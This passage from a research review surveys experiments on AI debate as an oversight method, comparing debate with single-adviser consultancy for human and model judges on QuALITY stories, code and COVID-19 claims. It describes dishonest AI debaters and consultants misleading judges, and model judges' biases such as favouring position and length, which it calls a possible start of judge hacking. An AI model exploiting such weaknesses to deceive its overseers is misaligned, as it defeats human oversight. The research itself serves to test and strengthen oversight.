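| Gave too much weight to the honest debater's superficial behaviour | 13% | 3 |
| Stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 2 |
| Was persuaded by rhetoric and style | 8% | 2 |

With so few cases, the order of the first three means very little, because two or three different debates could have reversed it. The low figure for rhetoric is more interesting, since a common worry about debate is that the smoother talker will win. Even if the superficial-behaviour cases count as style, style played a part in at most five of the 24 losses. But the researchers based these labels on transcripts and the judges' comments, and people don't always know when style has swayed them.

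In 46% of the lost debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence that was in the story, which made this the most common label. The researchers did not find obfuscated arguments, which had troubled Barnes and Christiano, to be a significant problem here. A dispute about a short story rarely needs a long chain of reasoning, and the debaters could point to the text.

Seven debates were lost to false intuition, a notable number given that these judges started with no opinion. Questions on which people already hold firm views should be harder, but neither hidden-text study tested them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later studied such questions, with debaters who cite outside sources to a judge with limited access to the evidence.

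Some judges were much better than others. The best two, both authors of the study, gave the right verdict in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half of the group was right at least 90% of the time. Judges with a true accuracy of 84% would have about a 1 in 500 chance of getting all 36 right. The real odds are less extreme because these two were singled out after the fact for having the best results. They also helped design the protocol, so they are not typical judges. Still, the result suggests that care and practice could remove many of the remaining errors.

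Judges were overconfident when they felt most certain. In human debates where they gave an answer at least 95% probability, they were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident after debates and overconfident after consultancies. Overall calibration was best in human debate, with an expected calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.17 in human consultancy.

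### Language models as debaters, with trained judges

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. To make it as persuasive as they could without further training, they used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of each argument and a second model, which cannot see the story, picks the version most likely to convince a judge. In the main experiment N was 16. A debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A consultant could write twice as much per turn, so the judge received at most 900 words in either format.

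| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Both human and GPT-4-Turbo judges were more accurate with a consultant than unaided, so debate did not beat consultancy merely because consultants made judges less accurate, a possibility the 2023 study had left open. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over the unaided baseline for both kinds of judge. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy without the story and its accuracy with the full text.

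The human test was also larger, with 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy clearly when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and narrowly when they could take part (p = 0.048). The unaided accuracy of 60% is less certain. A judge can't answer the same question twice, so the researchers measured unaided accuracy afterwards on a separate batch of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder to guess. But across seven batches of questions and several versions of the debaters, the accuracy of people reading finished GPT-4 debates stayed between 86% and 92%. Differences between batches can't easily explain their 28-point gain.

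The researchers selected these judges for skill rather than sampling the public at random. They hired 30 fluent English speakers with good general reasoning skills, at $35 an hour, through a platform that recruits by referral. In the first week, each of them judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after every verdict. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories without ever seeing the answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as poor, which left 21 judges.

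The researchers selected judges by agreement, without using correct answers, because a real overseer would have none for the questions that matter. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by accuracy gave nearly the same order. But the method depends on the majority being right. If most of the 30 judges had shared a systematic error, the researchers would have kept those who made it and dismissed the rest. That risk is small with obscure short stories, but it could be serious on a subject where popular belief is wrong.

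The training had to cover confidence as well as accuracy. The researchers first showed judges a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many judges concluded that they should always be as confident as possible. The researchers then removed the score and had the remaining judges spend an hour or two on a calibration game. In the main test, judges were somewhat underconfident after debates, which is safer than being overconfident. When the researchers kept only verdicts from finished debate transcripts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

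Pooling the verdicts of several human judges, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, raised accuracy in debate further, from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This would be expected if many of the errors were random. But each judge read a freshly generated debate, so some of the errors that cancelled out may have been the debaters' rather than the judges'.

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts and found that judges had overlooked or misread something in 25% of the lost debates, broadly in line with the earlier study. False intuition accounted for only 5%, and their list of causes does not include rhetoric. By far the most common cause was again a mistake by the honest debater, who had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the lost debates.

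### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

The best-known finding of the 2024 study is about how judge accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. The researchers made 20 debaters of varying strength from four models, using best-of-N sampling and a technique in which the model revises its argument after criticism. The debaters played 40 matches on 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and each pair argued both sides. The researchers used the results to give each debater an Elo rating for persuasiveness. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions and measured how often the judge was right.

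The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Debaters were generally more convincing when they argued for the correct side, and this advantage grew with their overall persuasiveness. So when researchers selected arguments only for their power to win, the judge chose the correct side more often. The original proposal depends on this pattern, because training also rewards debaters only for winning.

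In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. The consultants improved mostly at arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the developers' training had already made these models good at defending true answers, which left more room to improve at defending false ones. A consultant also has no opponent to point out what it has left out.

The debate result warrants caution. The best predictor of a debater's rating was the model it ran on, and a more capable model presumably also understands the story better. The stronger debaters quoted longer passages and made up fewer quotations. Their persuasiveness therefore came in large part from being better at finding and citing the relevant text, which unsurprisingly helped the judge. The result may not hold for a debater that became more persuasive by learning the judge's weaknesses, and best-of-16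 sampling optimizes for persuasiveness only mildly compared with training.

The pattern also depended on whether the judge matched the model that selected the arguments. When GPT-4-Base selected them instead, judge accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. Human judges partly confirmed the pattern, since they were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But the two weaker debaters led to very similar results, even though their ratings were 139 points apart and the better of them was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo, which suggests that people and models differ somewhat in what they find convincing.

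Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They wrote 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rational argument, appeals to authority and deception, and ran tournaments on QuALITY questions for 20 generations. In every style but one, they discarded the least successful half of the prompts each generation and had a model write variations on the rest. In one experiment, the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions was 0.892, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

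That experiment used a small model and only ten questions. The correlation also includes the remaining style, deliberately inept persuasion, which probably makes the relationship look stronger. In another run, rational argument led for most of the tournament, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues stopped there, so nobody knows whether judge accuracy would have fallen if deception had kept its lead.

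### What a model judge needs

Khan and colleagues also compared different judges on the same debates. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, however strong the debaters were. Using a better judge clearly improved accuracy in debate but hardly changed it in consultancy. That makes sense if judges in consultancy are limited by what the adviser withholds, which a better judge still can't see.

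Longer debates did not improve accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after six rounds as after one, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate after the second, apparently because it could not keep track of a longer argument. The researchers still chose three rounds so that each side could criticise the other and then defend itself.

Some simple changes improved the verdicts. Asking GPT-4-Turbo for several verdicts and taking the majority removed 19% of its errors in debate but slightly lowered its accuracy in consultancy, presumably because it made the same mistake each time. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few past debates with their correct answers raised its accuracy by about six points. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on correct verdicts also helped, but training it to imitate human judges' written reasoning made it worse.

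The model judges had biases that could have spoiled the experiment. They often favoured the answer in a particular position, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict because the order had changed, while remaining more than 98% confident. The researchers therefore showed the model judge every debate twice, with the order swapped the second time. Model judges also preferred longer arguments. Debaters' ratings rose when they wrote 200 or 300 words instead of 100, so the researchers rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

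These controls make the published accuracies more trustworthy, but judge hacking could begin with the preference for length, which a debater could discover on its own during training.

### Quotations and questions

Because the software marked genuine quotations, a debater could misinterpret the story but couldn't easily invent a passage. When Khan and colleagues first instructed the model judges, the judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions and tested them by altering the labels in finished debates. Relabelling one side's quotations as unverified now hurt that side, as it should.

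They also tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates in three forms: with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, because the dishonest side could then lie freely. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate, since the arguments gave more help to the side with the weaker evidence. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they mostly used the quotations to decide.

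Letting judges ask questions made no such difference. Human judges who could comment between rounds were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished debate, and model judges did worse when a model asked the questions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debaters towards points the judges were unsure about. One possible explanation is that the opposing debater already raises most of the objections a good judge would raise. Another is that these debaters did not make good use of the questions. The experiment gives little support to Michael and colleagues' view that an active judge is valuable.

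### Better judging or better evidence?

The results of both studies depended heavily on the quotations. The main doubt is therefore that debate may have raised accuracy by giving judges evidence rather than by helping them evaluate arguments.

Outside debate, seeing the source text has helped judges more than being a better model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked model judges to find errors in AI-written text, with and without the source that the text had to be consistent with. On one set of claims, the best judge without the source scored 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source scored 0.775, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, a judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole text.

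Debaters in the 2023 study showed their judges even less, with the judge seeing 3.5% of the story by the end of an average debate between people. If those were the right lines, an attentive reader might have reached the correct answer from them alone. Neither study included the comparison that would settle this, in which the judge reads the same amount of text, chosen by a neutral party, without any arguments.

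The amount of evidence cannot explain the result, because human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were less accurate. The result depended on who chose the evidence. In a debate, someone with a motive to find the damaging line is always looking for it. That would be valuable in its own right for anyone who must rely on an AI system's account of documents too long to read.

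But this is only part of what the theory predicts. The exchange of criticism should also expose bad reasoning. Comparing a full debate with a judge's unaided guess can't distinguish the two effects. Elasky and colleagues later used a more informative control, in which the judge sees the first answer and the critic's opening response but none of the rebuttals that follow.

The doubt matters most when the judge can read the whole problem and the debaters have nothing hidden to quote. Khan and colleagues tried debate on exam questions of this kind before they turned to hidden stories, and found almost no benefit. Carro and colleagues also gave their debaters no private source, and found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker models.

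## Human judges who gained little from help: short time, brief arguments and missing skills

Debate did not help human judges at first. In 2022 a group at New York University, some of whom later worked on the 2023 study of human debaters, ran two experiments on QuALITY questions. Judges read the arguments and could look at the story for a limited time. The arguments did not make judges more accurate in either experiment.

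### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, using at most 500 characters and one to three quotations from the story. They earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a correct answer they had argued for and 50 cents for a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The two arguments did not respond to each other.

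The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They could take as long as they liked to read the question, then had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. In one condition, they saw only the story. In the second, they also saw the writers' quotations and could click on one to jump to its place in the text. The third added the arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge answered the same question in more than one condition.

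The researchers chose each wrong answer because it had misled hurried readers in the original QuALITY tests, because people who had read the whole story thought it was the best distractor, or for both reasons.

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
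| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Judges who saw both the quotations and the arguments did slightly worse on all three kinds of question than those who saw only the quotations.

Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 51 said they used the arguments. Another 21 said they ignored them, some after finding them too misleading. Judges who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Each extra quotation supporting an answer made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose it, whether or not it was correct. Persuasion researchers would expect people in a hurry to lean towards the side with more material in this way.

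The time limit does not seem to explain why arguments helped judges so little. Reading two full-length arguments and their quotations, nearly 400 words, would take an ordinary reader about a minute and a half and leave no time to check anything against the story. But the median judge who saw arguments answered after only 57 seconds, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. During the writing phase, Parrish and colleagues gave a separate group of 55 judges limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, and the small gains from extra time were largest for judges who saw only the story.

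The researchers concede that 120 seconds may still have been too short. The pay also gave judges little reason to slow down. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right, so a judge with 70% accuracy could expect 43 cents from a new question. Spending another minute on the current one would have earned another 4 cents on average if it raised the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points.

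### Adding a reply

Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed to help judges because neither side answered the other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), for which professional writers wrote a counter-argument to each original argument.

They also chose the judges more carefully and gave them more time. From 144 applicants they hired 32 freelancers, then kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Each judge had up to five minutes to decide after the opening arguments and another five after the counter-arguments, with access to the story throughout. Judges could also abstain, and at first the bonuses made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. But judges were overconfident, and several said they disliked appearing indecisive, so the researchers raised the threshold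 to 75%.

These were the verdicts at the second stage:

| Abstaining pays below | Judge saw | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% confidence | The same, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% confidence | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
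| 75% confidence | The same, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The counter-arguments didn't help either. Under the first set of bonuses, judges who saw arguments were right 78% of the time both before and after reading the counter-arguments.

Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why the judges gained little from the arguments. When Parrish and colleagues graded a sample of the arguments out of 10, the averages ranged from 7.1 to 7.9, with the honest side slightly ahead. About nine in ten counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to answer. The researchers suspect the questions were part of the problem. Some had one plainly false answer, but others, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, one better than the other.

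### What the later studies did differently

The successful hidden-text experiments used the same source of questions but differed from the 2022 studies in several ways at once.

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per decision | Debaters' quotations only | Debaters' quotations only |
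| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average; the judge decided | 3 |
| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes | In one version |
| Judges | 194 online workers | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | 19 debaters and researchers | Best 21 of 30 recruits |
| Debate compared with | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | A single adviser | A single adviser, and no help |

No study has varied these features of the 2022 design one at a time, so nobody can say for certain which of them mattered. However, some indirect evidence counts against several of the possible explanations.

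The number of rounds probably doesn't explain why judges gained so little. The second round didn't help in the two-turn study, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that a model judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Preventing judges from commenting is also an unlikely cause, since Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference between human judges who could comment and those who only read. Poor judges or a very short time limit can't fully explain the result either, because the judges in the two-turn study were selected and had five minutes.

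Access to the story is a more likely explanation for the small gain. Judges who can open the story at the quoted line and read the surrounding paragraphs need a debater less. In the two-turn study, more than 80% of the answers such judges gave were correct without their reading any arguments. The majority vote of QuALITY's untimed readers matched the answer key on only 89.1% of the hard questions, so arguments could add little. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had more room to improve because they started from 60%.

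The measured gain also depends heavily on the comparison. Khan and colleagues measured their 28-point gain against judges who had only the question. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with judges who had the story and both sides' quotations. If they had compared it with the story alone, their single-turn study would have shown a gain of 1 to 5 points, depending on the kind of question.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. People in the 2022 studies, like the model judge of Khan and colleagues, were slightly less accurate with arguments than with quotations alone, though the difference may have been chance. We still don't know whether arguments help human judges who can't see the story more than quotations alone would, because neither hidden-text study showed people only the quotations.

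### Judges who could not read the code

Anyone who judged a QuALITY debate could have answered the question after an hour of reading the story. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to create a much wider gap between judges and debaters by using judges with no programming experience. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the output the function would produce. Either two language models argued for opposite outputs, or a single consultant argued for one output. The judge could question the debaters or consultant and use a search engine.

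The project ran two pilots with five people who had already worked as judges for Khan and colleagues. There was no unaided baseline.

| | Easier problems, argued by GPT-4-Turbo | Harder problems, argued by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability on the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
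| Average probability on the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. Given the numbers 8 and 3, it records the remainder when 8 is divided by 3, subtracts 3 from 8, and repeats with the result until nothing is left. The numbers 8, 5 and 2 all leave a remainder of 2, so the output is 222. The other option was 22, which is 8 in base 3. At a glance the code looks like a standard routine for converting numbers to another base, so even someone who knows a little programming might choose 22.

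The judges here lacked skill rather than information, since the whole function was on the screen. No quotation could have settled the matter, so a judge had to follow the loop step by step or decide whom to believe.

Some judges learned to follow the code. One reported working through the computation and arriving at one of the two answers. Others looked for signs that an advocate was lying badly. In one session, a consultant had to defend the claim that the text "Hello world" contains a sentence beginning with the word "I", and resorted to abstract and metaphorical interpretation. Another consultant asserted that 14 is less than 5. Judges caught these advocates without needing to understand the program, but the same approach would fail against an advocate who lied consistently. It was not fully reliable in these sessions either, because honest debaters sometimes contradicted themselves too.

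The published averages imply that seven of the 20 consultants defended a wrong answer and that none of the seven fooled the judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of their dishonest sessions. The postmortem therefore does not treat the pilots as a negative result for debate. If a lone adviser can't mislead a novice, an opponent has no deception to expose, and the experiment doesn't represent the situation debate is meant for.

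The team dropped the project mainly because the models argued badly. On easy problems, GPT-4-Turbo made vague arguments for wrong answers, while Claude 3 Opus often refused to mislead the judge or switched to the correct side. On harder problems, the honest side also made many mistakes. Giving the dishonest model a doctored record of the program's steps to argue from had little effect. The author thought the experiment would need models trained to argue persuasively for wrong answers, which the team did not have.

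The judges also rarely used the search engine, averaging between 0.8 and 2.3 searches per session depending on the pilot and the format. Several times they searched for a variable name, which the programmer makes up, because they couldn't tell it from a term in the language. This is a serious weakness because a skilled dishonest debater could invent a consistent set of false rules for Python, and a judge who doesn't know the language could expose them only by checking an outside source. But knowing what to look up takes some of the skill the judge lacks. One reader of the postmortem suggested that judges ask both debaters what to search for, which these judges had apparently not thought of.

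### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

People can also appear to supervise a model well without evaluating anything it tells them. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with worse results on the factual questions, which came from a broad set of exam questions called MMLU. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people had sent none. Data from a replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

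Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose that each question has two options, the model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest. Alone, the person scores 65%. If the person answers the 30% they know and accepts the model's answer on the others, the pair scores 82.5% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75), provided the model is equally accurate on both groups of questions. The pair scores higher than either the person or the model alone, without the person ever spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. The gain over the model alone shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the pair would score 98.6%.

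The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern also didn't appear in the QuALITY half of the data, where people had no prior knowledge of the stories. Still, this behavior is a plausible explanation for some of the gain.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, which tested simpler kinds of help than the multi-round debates in the rest of the evidence. The two-option questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In both experiments the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who always deferred to it would have scored 75%.

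In the first, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read a pair of model-written arguments, one for each answer. This was the closest the study came to a debate, but neither argument replied to the other. Recchia and colleagues report in the extended version of the paper that participants were 55% accurate before any help. Afterwards, those who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly affect how much people improved.

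The arguments did make people less inclined to defer to the model. By the end, people who had read them had typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for everyone else. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where oversight matters. The researchers had not planned this accuracy comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

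Judges who were better at reasoning were only slightly more accurate. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms, but neither test predicted performance once the researchers took other factors into account. Two other reasoning tests showed no relationship with accuracy. However, each person answered only four questions, so the study measured individual accuracy very roughly, which would hide much of any real relationship.

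The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Domain experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

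From the first estimate to the last, participants multiplied the odds they gave the correct answer by about 3.2 on average. Worryingly, their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. But a beginner in a specialist subject may find no contradiction because they don't know where to look.

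Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. These scores suggest that some people can research unfamiliar subjects well without help, and that the difference between good and bad researchers can be much larger than the effect of the assistance tested here. The group is too small to show that the AI's answers held anyone back.

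### What these null results can rule out

The studies differ greatly in how large a benefit they can rule out. The single-turn study released arguments on about 1,470 questions, each judged three times per condition, for roughly 4,400 verdicts per condition. With that many verdicts, chance would rarely account for a difference of more than two or three points, so the study is very unlikely to have missed a ten-point benefit from brief arguments. The 48-question experiment by Recchia and colleagues is similarly precise, and the research list is unlikely to have raised accuracy on those questions by even two points.

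Their smaller experiment is less conclusive. It found a four-point difference between people who did and didn't see opposing arguments, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about ten. Debate's lead over consultancy in the study by Michael and colleagues was also ten points, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of that size. For comparison, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge one debate each and could only narrow the average effect of rhetorical tricks to between 2.9 and 14.2 points.

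The code pilots were too small to rule out much. Judges reached the correct verdict in 16 of 20 debates, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%. With consultancy, 19 of 20 verdicts were correct, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in three even if every verdict were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because five people judged the same few problems.

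Even the precise results apply only to the conditions tested. The 2022 studies show that short written arguments add little for people who can look at the story and already have the best quotations from both sides. They don't show what happens when the judge has no access to the text or needs a debater to explain a difficult step. They also don't show that people benefit only when something is hidden from them, since the human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues benefited without any hidden text.

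## Judges who start with a belief, alone and in panels

The judges in the hidden-text experiments had never heard of the stories, so they started with no opinion about them. Someone who checks an AI system's answers about vaccines or energy policy will usually have an opinion already. If that opinion is wrong, one debater is sure to attack it. But the other will defend it fluently, and persuasion researchers have long found that people more readily accept evidence for their own side.

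Two studies recorded what judges believed before a debate and whether they changed their minds. One used claims about COVID-19, on which many people have firm views, and the other used scientific developments that few people know much about.

### Sorting judges by what they believe

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. They selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

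These judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from an existing dataset whose labels are based on journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The researchers gave the debaters web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the false answer, but the judges could not read those pages.

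The sorting separated judges by attitude more than by accuracy. Before hearing any argument, sceptics gave the right answer about 61% of the time and mainstream judges about 64%. Someone can distrust vaccines and still be right about cloth masks, so comparing the two groups does not show how judges who start out wrong about a claim differ from those who start out right.

Carro and colleagues tied the belief more closely to the question. They chose ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. For each topic, they also wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false, in which the false statement fits the false belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should also think that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic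 passenger flight, when in fact it banned such flights. They call judges grounded if they hold the true general belief and erroneous if they hold the false one. Among the people who later read a debate and answered the same question again, grounded judges started with 62% of their specific answers right and erroneous judges with 20%.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, writing at most 100 words per round. They had no private source, though they knew far more about the topics than the judges did. Each debater had to argue from its assigned general belief throughout, which sometimes forced the dishonest side into an absurd position. In the supersonic debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest side, writing its opening at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A debater free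 to choose its own arguments could have defended the same answer less clumsily, so the study may overstate how easily debate exposes a falsehood.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them. One of the "true" beliefs is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ. A well-informed judge who rejected it would be counted as mistaken.

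### Debate against a single adviser

Both studies compared debate with consultancy and asked judges for an answer before and after each session.

| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream on COVID-19 | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream on COVID-19 | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical on COVID-19 | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical on COVID-19 | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
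| People in the study by Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People in the study by Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, judges were 70.1% accurate after debate and 60.0% accurate after consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues call these gaps improvements, but they compare the two formats rather than the judges' final and first answers. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy lowered accuracy among mainstream judges and raised it among sceptics.

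The researchers tested whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs and found no significant difference (p = 0.13), so the results do not show that debate works better for people with mainstream views. The 4.7-point gap among sceptics was not significant by itself either (p = 0.2).

Consultancy misled judges most when they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. In those sessions, only 39.5% of mainstream judges and 60.9% of sceptics were still right at the end. Across all consultancy sessions, the published counts imply that the consultant won 84% of the time when defending the truth and 63% when defending a falsehood, a truth advantage of 21 points. In debate, the honest side won 70% of the time and the dishonest side 30%, a truth advantage of 40 points.

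This comparison has a serious problem because all 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited back 51 of them for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and selected for careful reasoning, and either difference could explain part of the ten-point lead. Their first answers were only slightly better than the consultancy group's, but careful reasoning might help only once judges have arguments to assess. The seven-point gain within debate doesn't depend on this comparison, though it can't show that two debaters helped more than a neutral summary of the evidence would have.

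In the later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people also judged claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably smaller.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across five conditions and avoided the problem of practice by giving each person a single session. Of the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 19 moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. That gain was significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Of the 80 people in consultancy, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

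Carro and colleagues report no direct test between debate and consultancy for human judges, and a gain in one condition but not the other does not by itself show that the conditions differ. A rough calculation from their counts puts debate nine points ahead in final accuracy, but the true difference could plausibly range from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The difference in improvement is clearer, with debate judges gaining about 19 points more than consultancy judges and a plausible range of 2 to 36. Part of that may be luck, since the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

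Although debate improved the judges' accuracy, the final figure of 57.6% is also low. The judges gave 53 right answers out of 92, and with two options per question, that result can't be reliably distinguished from chance. The researchers had balanced the sample so that about half the judges held the false general belief, which kept the starting accuracy down.

### How firmly the judge holds the belief

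Rahman and colleagues also divided judges by confidence in their first answer. This is the closest either study comes to testing judges who firmly hold a mistaken belief.

| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers lost: debate | Right answers lost: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
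| 40–70% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| 70–100% | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

After a debate, judges who had been unsure corrected about three in five of their wrong answers, while the most confident judges corrected one in three. The researchers did not test this trend, but it is consistent with confident judges discounting the argument against their answer.

Debate protected right answers better than consultancy did, and the difference was significant at every level of confidence. This is probably because one debater always defends the right answer, whereas a dishonest consultant argues against it unopposed. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. The differences in the two columns on wrong answers are all small enough to be chance, and consultancy was slightly ahead among the most confident judges.

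Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern for confidence. Judges who were less sure beforehand gained about four points more than the others, wherever the researchers drew the line between the groups, but the difference was never significant. Some of the difference could arise without persuasion, since people who guess often change their guess. But guessing can't fully explain the difference in the COVID-19 study. If the unsure judges had only been guessing again, they would have abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones, but they abandoned wrong ones five times as often.

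Erroneous judges also gained more than grounded ones. Their accuracy rose from 20% before the debate to 44% after it, while grounded judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own after correction, and the erroneous judges had much more room to improve.

### Confidence afterwards, and related questions

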